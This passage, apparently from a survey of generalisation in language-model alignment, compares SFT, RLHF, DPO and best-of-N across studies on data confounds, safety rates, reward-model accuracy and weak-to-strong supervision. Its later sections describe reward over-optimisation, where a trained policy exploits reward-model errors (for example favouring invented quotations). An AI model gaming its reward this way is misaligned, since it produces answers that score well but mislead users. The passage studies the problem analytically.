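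Covering every combination soon becomes impractical, since two options for each of the four features already give 16. Eight well-chosen test sets are enough for every pair of options from different features, such as a language other than English and expert annotators, to occur twice. Researchers can then estimate each feature's average effect on the gain without confusing it with another feature's effect.

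Using more test sets need not cost more than using larger ones. At the rate that Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers in 2023, about 30 cents per prompt, human judgements for one model cost about $480 for ten test sets of 160 prompts, the same as for two test sets of 800. The extra work is in finding the sets and checking that they are separate, since two benchmarks with prompts from the same collection provide little more evidence than one.

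Before they see any results, researchers should fix the list of test sets, the judge, the number of prompts, the measure of generalisation and the smallest gain they would consider important. They can base the number of prompts and training runs on a pilot study with models that won't appear in the final comparison. They should publish the gain or loss on every test set, because readers need the spread as much as the average to judge how the method might do on a set of their own.

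## Training data size and variety as rival explanations

A gain that recurs across ten varied test sets and several training runs is probably real, but it may still come from the training data. The fifth premise requires that it come from the method. To check this, we need to know what data each model was trained on, and rival alignment methods seldom use the same training data.

SFT trains a model only on demonstrations, which are example answers to imitate, whereas RLHF adds preference pairs and often more prompts without answers. The answers in the demonstrations and the preference pairs can also come from different sources. In AlpacaFarm, text-davinci-003 generated the demonstrations, and the SFT model generated the answers in the preference pairs.

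### What each method learned from

The next table shows how much data went into three of the experiments. The AlpacaFarm figures come from Dubois and colleagues.

| Experiment | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Prompts for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, summaries | 116,722 | 92,858 | The same 116,722 posts |
| Kirk and colleagues, instructions (AlpacaFarm) | About 10,000 | About 10,000 | About 20,000 others |
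| Zheng and colleagues, dialogue | 52,000 conversations | 161,000 | Not given in the main text |

Even these counts can be uncertain. Kirk and colleagues give about 64,000 comparisons for the summarisation reward model in their main text, but an appendix lists 92,858 for training alone. Anyone repeating the experiment with the same amount of data has to guess which figure applies.

For summaries, reinforcement learning added no new posts but much more training. SFT went through the posts once, in about 900 updates. Reinforcement learning added 3,000 updates, during which the policy wrote 192,000 summaries (256 in each of 750 rounds), or about 1.6 per post. For instructions, RLHF added about 20,000 prompts that the SFT model had not been trained on. If 5% of AlpacaFarm's prompts have several linked steps, the SFT model was trained on about 500 of these, and RLHF added another 1,000.

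RLHF held up better than SFT on unfamiliar prompts and beat best-of-16 only in the instruction experiments. In those experiments, RLHF had extra training prompts, which best-of-16 does not train on. Two tasks can't establish that the extra prompts were responsible, since different teams trained the two sets of models and the tasks have little in common. But the difference in training data explains the pattern at least as well as the algorithm does.

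Kirk and colleagues write that they separate the effects of dataset and training method by using unfamiliar test sets. These tests show how well each trained model generalises, but they can't separate the two effects, because each model's results still reflect both its method and its data. Separating them takes additional training runs. One could train PPO only on the prompts used for SFT, or add demonstrations for the 20,000 extra prompts to the SFT data. One could also continue SFT on the winning answer from each preference pair, which would train the model on the same prompts and preferred answers without reinforcement learning.

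Defenders of RLHF can argue that preference pairs should count as part of the method, because SFT cannot use the information that one answer is better than another, and developers choose between whole procedures. This argument is fair when a developer is choosing which existing model to release, but weaker when there is still money to spend, because the budget for preference pairs could buy more demonstrations instead. It also doesn't support the claim that reinforcement learning itself improves generalisation, for example by training the policy on its own answers.

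Some of Zheng and colleagues' results have the same problem. They trained their SFT model on shared conversations about subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained the policies on 161,000 preference samples, many of them about harmful requests. Much of their method's large lead over SFT on harmful requests may therefore come from the subject of the added data.

### Safety training that one model missed

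The safety results of Janiak and colleagues show how large such a confound can be. One of their measures is the false acceptance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers with inappropriate or dangerous information. The next table gives this rate as a percentage for answers sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
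|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3 | 54.0 | 88.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |

On DataAdvisor, the SFT model complied with harmful requests 91.4% of the time and the PPO model 0.4%. This gap may partly reflect the training data, because the SFT model had no safety training, whereas safety examples made up more than half of the later training data. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations and call the design non-standard.

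Let $F(m,d)$ be the false acceptance rate of method $m$ after training on data $d$. The difference between the two models then has two parts:

$$F(\text{SFT},\text{no safety}) - F(\text{PPO},\text{safety}) = \underbrace{F(\text{SFT},\text{no safety}) - F(\text{SFT},\text{safety})}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{F(\text{SFT},\text{safety}) - F(\text{PPO},\text{safety})}_{\text{method}}$$

The study has no SFT model trained on safety data, so we can't directly separate the effect of the data from the effect of the method in the gap between SFT and PPO. The closest substitute is ORPO, which imitates the preferred answers and adds a preference term. If we use ORPO in place of the missing model, the data account for 10.0 of the 11.3 points between SFT and PPO on familiar requests (88%). They account for 18.9 of 39.9 points on BeaverTails and 41.3 of 91.0 on DataAdvisor, both a little under half.

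The data would then explain nearly all of PPO's advantage on familiar requests, but the method would explain about half of it on unfamiliar ones. This is some of the study's best evidence that the method matters for generalisation. PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO all used the same safety examples, yet their rates on DataAdvisor range from 0.4% to 50.1%.

ORPO is an imperfect substitute for imitation alone, because its preference term may have made the model safer, in which case the calculation overstates the data's contribution. ORPO's settings may also have suited the task badly. Its learning rate was eight times that of DPO, and for PPO the researchers tuned the KL penalty after seeing false refusals rise steeply in models that drifted too far. Janiak and colleagues also report no safety benefit from ORPO, although its false acceptance rate is less than half that of SFT on familiar requests and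 just over half on DataAdvisor. They may have meant that it did badly compared with the other methods.

Best-of-16 separates the data in a different way, because only its reward model had safety training. At a temperature of 1, where the candidates vary more, it still complied with 73.9% of the DataAdvisor requests, against 91.3% for SFT. If each candidate had an independent 91.3% chance of being harmful, all 16 would be harmful for only 23% of requests, and an ideal reward model would find a safe answer for the rest. So either the SFT model hardly ever refused certain requests, however many times it was sampled, or the reward model often chose a harmful answer when a refusal was available. PPO used the same reward model and complied with only 2.0%. The reward model had evidently learned enough to train a policy to refuse, but it helps little if it only selects among answers from a model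 without safety training.

Testing two more models would settle most of this. One is an SFT model trained on the safe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, which would show the effect of safety data without PPO. The other is a PPO model trained without safety data, which AlpacaFarm has already released.

### The dispute over imitation and reinforcement learning

Researchers have also debated this question outside preference training, using tasks that have right answers. The navigation example in Lambert's lecture comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which found the pattern in its title across text and image tasks when the rules or the appearance changed after training. The reinforcement learning started from an SFT model.

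In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The SFT models learned from 3,981 positions on a small grid, each with the correct move, and the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompt renamed the commands, for example to the numbers 1 to 4, the models' success rate fell to zero.

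The models could have failed because they hadn't learned the puzzle or because they ignored the new names. To find out which, the researchers built a version in which the prompt asks for numbers but the scoring accepts only the old words. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 93% of these puzzles, so it had learned to solve them but had also learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed.

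Lin and colleagues then replaced the command names in each training example with random words and defined those words in the prompt. They also tried chain-of-thought demonstrations, which give the reasoning before the move. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates on Sokoban in per cent. The figures for renamed commands are averages over three sets of names.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Renamed commands | Larger grid, two boxes |
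|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, moves only | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, varied names | 91 | 88 | 9 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 58 | 28 |
| SFT, varied names and reasoning | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 67 | 10 |

Varying the names raised success with new names from 0% to 88%, although the method stayed the same and the puzzles needn't have changed. This is the clearest available evidence that the effect of more varied data can be mistaken for a difference between methods. The improvement did not extend to the larger grid with two boxes, where the model trained on varied names did worse than the one without them, and only demonstrations with reasoning helped.

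The second task, an arithmetic card game, gave similar results. Face cards counted as 10 in training and as 5 or 7 in the test. A Llama model trained only on final answers got none of the changed games right. When the training data included varied rules and reasoning, the model solved 93% with either value, compared with 87% and 83% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still did better when the game used five cards instead of four, solving 37% compared with 23%.

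These results refute the claim that SFT can only memorise, but they are less convincing as evidence that SFT equals reinforcement learning. The demonstrations with reasoning came from another model that the researchers had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and they kept only its correct answers. The SFT model was therefore partly trained to copy solutions that reinforcement learning had produced. For every method, the researchers also reported the checkpoint with the best average score across the test conditions, including the unfamiliar ones. A developer couldn't select a checkpoint this way before deployment.

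The reinforcement-learning models may also have been weak baselines. The Llama model solved only 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles, so its low scores elsewhere are little evidence about generalisation. It was rewarded for matching a search program's move, which may have penalised other good moves. Lin and colleagues present varied prompts as part of their SFT method. If reinforcement learning trained with fixed commands, it is fairer to compare it with SFT that uses reasoning but not varied prompts. On renamed commands, reinforcement learning then scores 67% to SFT's 58% for Qwen, but 19% to SFT's 32% for Llama.

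The difference could also come from how far training moves the model from its starting point, rather than from variety. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that SFT makes a model forget more of its earlier abilities than reinforcement learning does, because reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model. Lin and colleagues tested this idea by adding a penalty to SFT that keeps the model closer to its starting point. The penalty helped with changed instructions, but less than varied prompts did. Drift may therefore be part of the cause, though the fixed prompts seem to matter more in these tasks.

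It is uncertain how much of this carries over to preferences. The researchers tested two tasks and two base models, and they say that open-ended writing needs further study. Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiments used the same posts in the same format for SFT and RLHF, so a fixed prompt alone couldn't explain a difference between them. A fixed prompt is a more plausible explanation when one method has a wider range of prompts than the other, as in AlpacaFarm.

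### When more data changes the winner

Even if two methods learn from identical data, a comparison between them may hold only for that amount of data. Their learning curves, which plot performance against training set size, can cross, so the method that does better with less data may do worse with more.

Regularisation shows why. A regulariser is an addition to training that holds a model back from fitting its data too closely, as the KL penalty does. Suppose researchers want to estimate how strongly people prefer answers that contain an example. The true strength is $\mu$, and each of $n$ judgements measures it with variance $\sigma^2$. A simple regulariser takes the average of the judgements and shrinks it towards zero by a fraction $\lambda$. The expected squared error is

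$$E(n) = (1-\lambda)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \lambda^2\mu^2$$

The first term is noise, which shrinkage reduces. The second is the error that shrinkage introduces, and more data can't remove it. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 100$, the errors are as follows.

| Judgements | Error without a regulariser | Error with $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

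With $\lambda$ fixed, the regulariser halves the error at 100 judgements but nearly triples it at 1,000, so two papers that used different amounts of data could correctly report opposite effects. Retuning $\lambda$ for each dataset size avoids this reversal, but the benefit still shrinks. At 1,000 judgements, the best $\lambda$, about 0.09, reduces the error only from 0.100 to 0.091.

Many methods meant to improve generalisation are regularisers in a broad sense, so their advantage may fade as developers collect more preferences. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. Their method, GRM, trains a reward model to keep predicting text while it learns to score answers, which preserves more of what it learned in pre-training. GRM was more accurate than an ordinary reward model on unfamiliar test sets when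 trained on either about 40,000 or about 400,000 preference pairs, and its lead was larger with the smaller training set.

Results at two data sizes are better evidence than a result at one, because GRM's benefit survived a tenfold increase in data. But two sizes are too few to show how the lead changes as data grows, and it might level off or disappear with a few million pairs. A developer with 40,000 pairs has a stronger reason to use GRM than a developer with far more.

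We know even less about how RLHF and SFT compare. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) noted that the literature lacked a comprehensive comparison of how the two scale. Kirk and colleagues had tried five sizes of OPT model, but each split of their Reddit data had only about 58,000 to 63,000 posts. Their results suggest how the methods compare in larger models, but not with more data.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the influence of data and algorithm more directly, by varying the preference data, the training algorithm, the reward model and the prompts for policy training one at a time. Better preference data made the largest difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. These figures are maximums, not averages, and the study didn't focus on unfamiliar prompts.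 Still, if changing the dataset can matter several times as much as changing the algorithm, a small lead for one method is weak evidence that the method is better unless both were trained on the same data.

### More data of the same kind

Learning curves account for the amount of training data, but whether more data helps on new prompts also depends on what the added examples contain. Li and colleagues proved that the error of an RLHF policy falls with the square root of the number of training prompts, and their proof relies on an assumption that bears on variety.

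They describe each answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ by a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x,a)$, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Training can only teach the policy about features that vary among its answers to the training prompts. The matrix $V_S$ records this variation for the training set $S$. The key assumption, which they call feature coverage, is that every possible answer to every possible prompt has features of the form

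$$\phi(x,a) = V_S\, b_S(x,a) + r_S(x,a), \qquad \|r_S(x,a)\| \le \epsilon_n, \qquad \epsilon_n = O(1/n)$$

The first part combines directions that the training data cover, with coefficients $b_S$. The remainder $r_S$ is the part the data don't cover, and by assumption it shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$ as the number of prompts $n$ grows.

For prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, this is reasonable, because a larger sample will include more of the rare cases. For prompts of a new kind it may be false. A million forum posts may never produce two summaries that differ in whether they state a legal duty correctly. The remainder then stays at some fixed size $\epsilon$, and the stability term in the error bound can't fall below

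$$4R\epsilon + 4RC\sqrt{R\epsilon}$$

where $R$ limits the size of the weights and $C$ the size of the features. No number of extra posts removes this term.

Suppose a policy loses 5 points of win rate on contracts because the posts it was trained on lack something it needs, and another $1000/\sqrt{n}$ points because it has seen only $n$ posts. It loses 15 points with 10,000 posts, 10 with 40,000 and 6 with a million. Adding a few thousand contracts could recover more than the 4 points gained from the last 960,000 posts. The Sokoban results fit this, since new command names in the training data helped with other new names but not with larger puzzles.

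Variety also affects the bound when coverage holds, because the bound's constant grows with the ratio between the largest and the smallest non-zero amount of variation in $V_S$. A dataset in which nearly all prompts are of one kind therefore gives a weaker guarantee than a balanced one of the same size. Such an imbalance is easy to miss in a large dataset. Janiak and colleagues estimate that only 0.7% of the prompts in their Alpaca-based training data are requests for a summary, which would be about 70 of 9,686.

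The theory is much simpler than real preference training. Li and colleagues assume that the true reward of every answer is known, so the number and quality of preference pairs play no part. They tested their results only in simulations with 24 and 32 features. A developer can't use the proof to work out how many prompts to collect.

### When prompts and preferences come from the same people

More data can also fail to help because of who provides it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat preference learning as a problem of causal inference. A reward model is supposed to predict which answer people would prefer if a feature of the answer changed. But most preference data are observational. Users with their own aims and tastes choose the prompts and often judge the answers too. A model may then attribute a user's preference to the prompt.

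Suppose experienced programmers write 95% of the coding prompts in a dataset and prefer the shorter answer 80% of the time. Beginners write the other 5% and prefer the longer answer 80% of the time. Overall, the longer answer wins 23% of comparisons on coding prompts, so a reward model trained without information about who is asking learns to favour short code without explanation. If a school then gives the assistant to beginners, the short answer will be the wrong choice 80% of the time, even though the prompts may look the same. With ten times as much data from the same website, the longer answer would still win 23% of comparisons.

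This kind of confounding can also distort comparisons between methods. If one method learns the pattern in the training data more precisely than another, it will score higher with the old users and lower with the beginners. The other method may then seem to generalise better only because it learned that pattern less precisely.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that developers make targeted interventions when collecting data. In the example, a developer could randomly assign coding prompts to experienced and inexperienced raters and record each rater's group. The reward model could then learn that the preference depends on the rater. This costs more than collecting whatever users provide, and the developer has to guess in advance which differences between people matter. But a few thousand comparisons collected this way could correct an error that would remain even with millions of ordinary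 comparisons.

### What a paper should report about its data

Readers can judge the fifth premise only if a paper describes the training data of every model in the comparison. The most useful details are these:

- The number of examples at each stage, with separate figures for demonstrations, preference pairs and prompts for reinforcement learning, and the number of passes over each.
- The number of unique prompts. Ouyang and colleagues obtained up to 36 pairs from one prompt, and at that rate 100,000 pairs would cover fewer than 2,800 prompts.
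- The sources of the prompts, the answers and the judgements, with the share of each kind of task.
- Any overlap between the training data of each model and the test sets.
- Results for several training sizes, with the settings tuned again for each size.

The first four take almost no extra effort, because researchers already need this information to train the models. The last takes more computing. A team with the 116,722 posts that Kirk and colleagues used could repeat the comparison on a quarter of them and then on a sixteenth. If computing is proportional to the number of examples, the two smaller rounds would add 31% to the computing needed for training, before any extra tuning. If one method's lead on news articles stayed the same from 7,000 posts to 117,000, the amount of data would be unlikely to explain it. If the lead shrank at each step, a developer with a million posts would have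 little reason to expect it to last.

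## From reward-model accuracy to the behaviour of the trained assistant

Testing a reward model on labelled pairs takes much less compute than comparing policies at several data sizes. Much of the evidence on generalisation in preference training, including the results for GRM, therefore consists of reward models' accuracy on pairs from new datasets. Using this evidence to draw conclusions about an assistant also requires assuming that a more accurate reward model produces a better policy and that the labelled pairs resemble the answers the policy will write.

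How relevant the accuracy is also depends on when the reward model is used. Best-of-N uses it to score answers to the users' own prompts, so it needs to be accurate on new prompts. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that RLHF applies the reward model only to training prompts. The finished policy then answers users without it. A reward model's accuracy on news articles is therefore directly relevant to best-of-N summaries of news, but only indirectly relevant to how a policy trained on forum posts will summarise news.

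### New prompts and new answers

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, separated the effect of new prompts from the effect of new answers. They tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of summaries. They then used a translation program to translate the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages. The calibration error is the average difference between the reward model's confidence in its choices and the share that are right.

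| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The reward model's accuracy fell more than three times as much on new answers as on new prompts, and new answers also made it overconfident. This matters because RLHF itself produces new answers.

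The small loss on new prompts is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, and accuracy fell less than they expected, even when the posts consisted entirely of random words. A reward model that can rank two summaries without a readable post must be relying largely on features of the summaries themselves, such as fluency or length. Such a model will seem robust to new prompts because it makes little use of the prompt, but it will fail where the right answer depends on the request, as many reward models did in RMGAP.

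The researchers also tried to detect unfamiliar examples from the scores alone, using $-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$ for a pair of answers with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. On this measure, a random pair of translated summaries looked less familiar than a random English pair 73% of the time. For translated posts, the figure was 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. One likely reason is that the measure depends on the absolute level of the scores, but Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between them.

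The study covers a single reward model, and machine translation is an unusual kind of distribution shift. Few users post in English and want a summary in German, and translation can obscure the difference that made people prefer one of the summaries.

### The reward inside a DPO model

A policy trained with DPO has an implicit reward, $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is higher the more training has raised an answer's probability. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024; not the team that ran the Sokoban experiments) compared this implicit reward with an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs. They used three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and three training datasets, with three seeds for each combination, and tested every model on five other datasets.

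On familiar data, both kinds of reward model averaged about 76.6% over the nine combinations. On the new datasets, the explicit model averaged 66.3% and the implicit one 63.5%. The researchers summarise this gap between the two models as 3% on average and 7% at most. The drop from familiar to new data was much larger, at about 10 points for the explicit model and 13 for the implicit one.

The two models' scores on familiar data match, so every measure of generalisation ranks them the same way here. The explicit model also scored higher on new data in over 90% of experiments, compared with 52% on familiar data. But with the smallest base model and training data from Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward was about one point more accurate on two of the five new datasets. It also scored higher on RewardBench, with 60.1% compared with 56.3%.

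Lin and colleagues think this may be a reason to prefer reinforcement learning to DPO. But the implicit reward's accuracy depends on how much training changed the probabilities of two given answers, not on how likely the policy is to write them. Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer a probability of one in a million and a bad one a probability of one in a thousand. DPO then makes the good answer 100 times as likely and the bad one 10 times as likely. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, yet the policy still writes the bad answer 100 times as often. A policy may also write good answers but rank other models' answers badly. In the small news test by Rafailov and colleagues, the DPO policy beat the PPO policy.

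### From one preference dataset to another

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on other datasets with the same broad aim. They studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

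The experiments used three helpfulness datasets (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). The researchers split each training set in half. They trained a weak teacher, either a Llama model with 1 billion parameters or a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, on the correct labels in one half and used it to label the other half. They then trained a student from the same family, with 8 billion parameters, only on the teacher's labels. All results are averages over three seeds.

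Let $A_w(S,E)$ be the teacher's accuracy on dataset $E$ after training on dataset $S$, and $A_m(S,E)$ the student's. For a new dataset $T$, the three metrics are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{WRG} &= A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)\\
\mathrm{AOG} &= A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)\\
\mathrm{NTS} &= \mathrm{AOG} - \max\big(0,\; A_w(S,S) - A_m(S,S)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The weak-to-strong raw gain (WRG) is the student's lead over its teacher on familiar data, and the absolute OOD gain (AOG) is its lead on the new dataset. The net transfer score (NTS) is AOG minus any amount by which the student fell behind its teacher on familiar data. If the student did not fall behind, NTS equals AOG.

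The table shows cases where a gain on familiar data came with little or no gain elsewhere. In naive training, the student copies the teacher's labels. The confidence method adds a term that rewards confident predictions, so the student copies fewer of the teacher's errors. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons for and against each answer, and the weak model chooses the label. ANCHOR is the researchers' own remedy.

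| Student, method and training data | WRG | New dataset | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | AOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SEAM, PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.36 | Anthropic Harmless | 63.58 | 55.09 | −8.49 |
| Qwen, ANCHOR, HelpSteer3 | 0.33 | Anthropic Helpful | 59.43 | 56.82 | −2.61 |
| Qwen, confidence, PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.23 | Anthropic Harmless | 63.58 | 63.19 | −0.39 |
| Llama, naive, Anthropic Harmless | 3.09 | RAIL | 88.49 | 88.49 | 0.00 |
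| Llama, naive, UltraFeedback | 1.74 | Anthropic Helpful | 62.14 | 62.74 | 0.60 |
| Llama, naive, HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | Anthropic Helpful | 52.96 | 54.42 | 1.46 |

Accuracy often varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.6. The loss of 0.39 points, which the paper gives as an example of negative transfer, could easily be due to chance, and so could ANCHOR's gain of 0.33 on familiar data. The differences in the first row are far larger than the standard error. That student clearly beat its teacher on PKU-SafeRLHF but did much worse on Anthropic Harmless.

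AOG can also be positive when a student generalises poorly, because the metric compares the student with its teacher and not with the student's own score on familiar data. In the last row, the student beat its teacher on both datasets, but its score fell from 75.7% on the familiar dataset to 54.4% on the unfamiliar one, barely better than guessing. Its AOG is positive only because the teacher did even worse.

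Le and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter models on correct labels. On a new dataset, these averaged 5.2 points below models trained on that dataset's own labels. Naive students averaged 6.4 points below, so about four fifths of their shortfall would remain even with perfect labels. The problem therefore affects ordinary reward models too. Its cause is hard to identify because the datasets differ in prompts, answers and labelling rules at once. For example, preferred answers average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3.

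ANCHOR penalises a student when its internal representations of an answer move away from those of the pre-trained model, an idea similar to GRM's. The researchers report that it was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons, but that total counts AOG and NTS separately even though ANCHOR's two scores were always equal. ANCHOR had the highest accuracy in 11 of the 24 tests on new datasets, counting ties as fractions. Its average accuracy was higher than naive training's by 1.1 points on familiar data and 0.9 points on new data, so its reward models were better on average but lost about as much accuracy as the naive ones between familiar and new data.

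### How policy training finds the errors

Everything so far concerns fixed pairs of responses. During RLHF, the policy changes in response to the reward model's scores, so rare errors matter much more than they do in a benchmark.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the SFT model's answers contains an invented quotation. The reward model wrongly scores these answers 0.5 points above all the others, which receive the same score. A benchmark of 1,000 pairs from the SFT model has an 82% chance of containing no such answer, so its accuracy will probably not reflect the error. Best-of-16 sampling will draw an invented quotation on 0.16% of prompts. But the exact solution of the RLHF objective with $\beta = 0.05$ multiplies the odds of these answers by about 22,000, so they make up 69% of the policy's answers.

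Real training stops short of that but can still end in over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against those, and scored the results with the gold model. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

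$$R(d) = d\,(a - c\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $c$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its training set. If $a = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and is back at its starting level at 55. For comparison, best-of-16 moves the policy by a divergence of at most 1.8. Adding a KL penalty during training did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence, so in these experiments the penalty helped no more than stopping early would have.

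The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve describes how win rates change with divergence under DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified model in which each answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most roughly

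$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, so it measures how much one prompt's comparisons reveal about another's. Training beyond $K \approx \log(pM)$ adds risk but no gain. Because the limit is logarithmic, raising $M$ from 10,000 to 100,000 with $p = 1$ raises the possible gain by only 12%. The researchers report that a curve of this shape explains 97 to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons.

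If $p$ is a tenth as large for a new kind of prompt, the limit on divergence falls as if nine tenths of the comparisons had been removed. A divergence that was safe on familiar prompts may then be too large. However, this conclusion assumes that rewards are independent, whereas a real reward model can score a new answer by its similarity to others.

### Predicting the policy from a benchmark

To test directly how well benchmark accuracy predicts a policy's performance, researchers have to train policies with several reward models and have people judge the results. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did this for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, using nine leading reward models and one base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The base model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model picked the preferred answer for every prompt,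 and the researchers used DPO to train a policy on the resulting pairs. They then put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

The policies' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216. Arena scores follow the Elo scale, so the best policy would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons. The base model scored 1178 without any of this training. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below it, within the margin of error, so four well-regarded reward models produced no detectable improvement.

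Accuracy on the benchmark's human preference pairs correlated with the Arena scores at 0.77, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. This is a harsh test of RewardBench, because Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that already did well on it, and a benchmark can separate bad models from good ones but still fail to show which of the good ones are excellent.

The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain because it is based on only nine reward models, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.95, and because the researchers compared 12 metrics across 12 domains before naming accuracy as the best predictor. The benchmark's preference pairs, most of the DPO prompts and the final votes also came from the same website. The experiment is good evidence that a benchmark can help to choose a reward model for that website's users, but it did not test whether the prediction holds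 for other users. The researchers limit the result to this base model and to DPO, and note that PPO may be more prone to over-optimisation.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the Arena score better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. If so, the lowest accuracy across many new datasets would be more useful to report than the average.

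Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark, from 1,865 mostly unpublished prompts. In most categories a reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, and leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. They report that scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results, but describe the benchmark only as a helpful signal for PPO. A PPO policy could do much worse if its reward model came from a different lineage of base models than the policy, however high that reward model scored. PPO results therefore depend on how the reward model and policy are paired, which a single leaderboard can't show.

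### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

One explanation, from Razin and colleagues, is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy learns from the differences between them. A reward model that gives 0.501 to a good answer and 0.500 to a bad one ranks them correctly, but with $\beta = 0.05$ even the exact RLHF solution raises the odds of the good answer over the bad one by just 2%.

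How quickly the policy can improve depends on reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers that the policy is currently likely to write. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for any fixed improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −⅓, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. Rescaling the scores may not help, because a reward model can give very different scores to answers the policy never writes and nearly equal scores to those it does.

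In their main experiment, an existing reward model provided the "true" preferences for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Accuracy, UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy, policy's own answers | Reward variance |
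|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Half and half | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on the policy's own answers | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| True scores, compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

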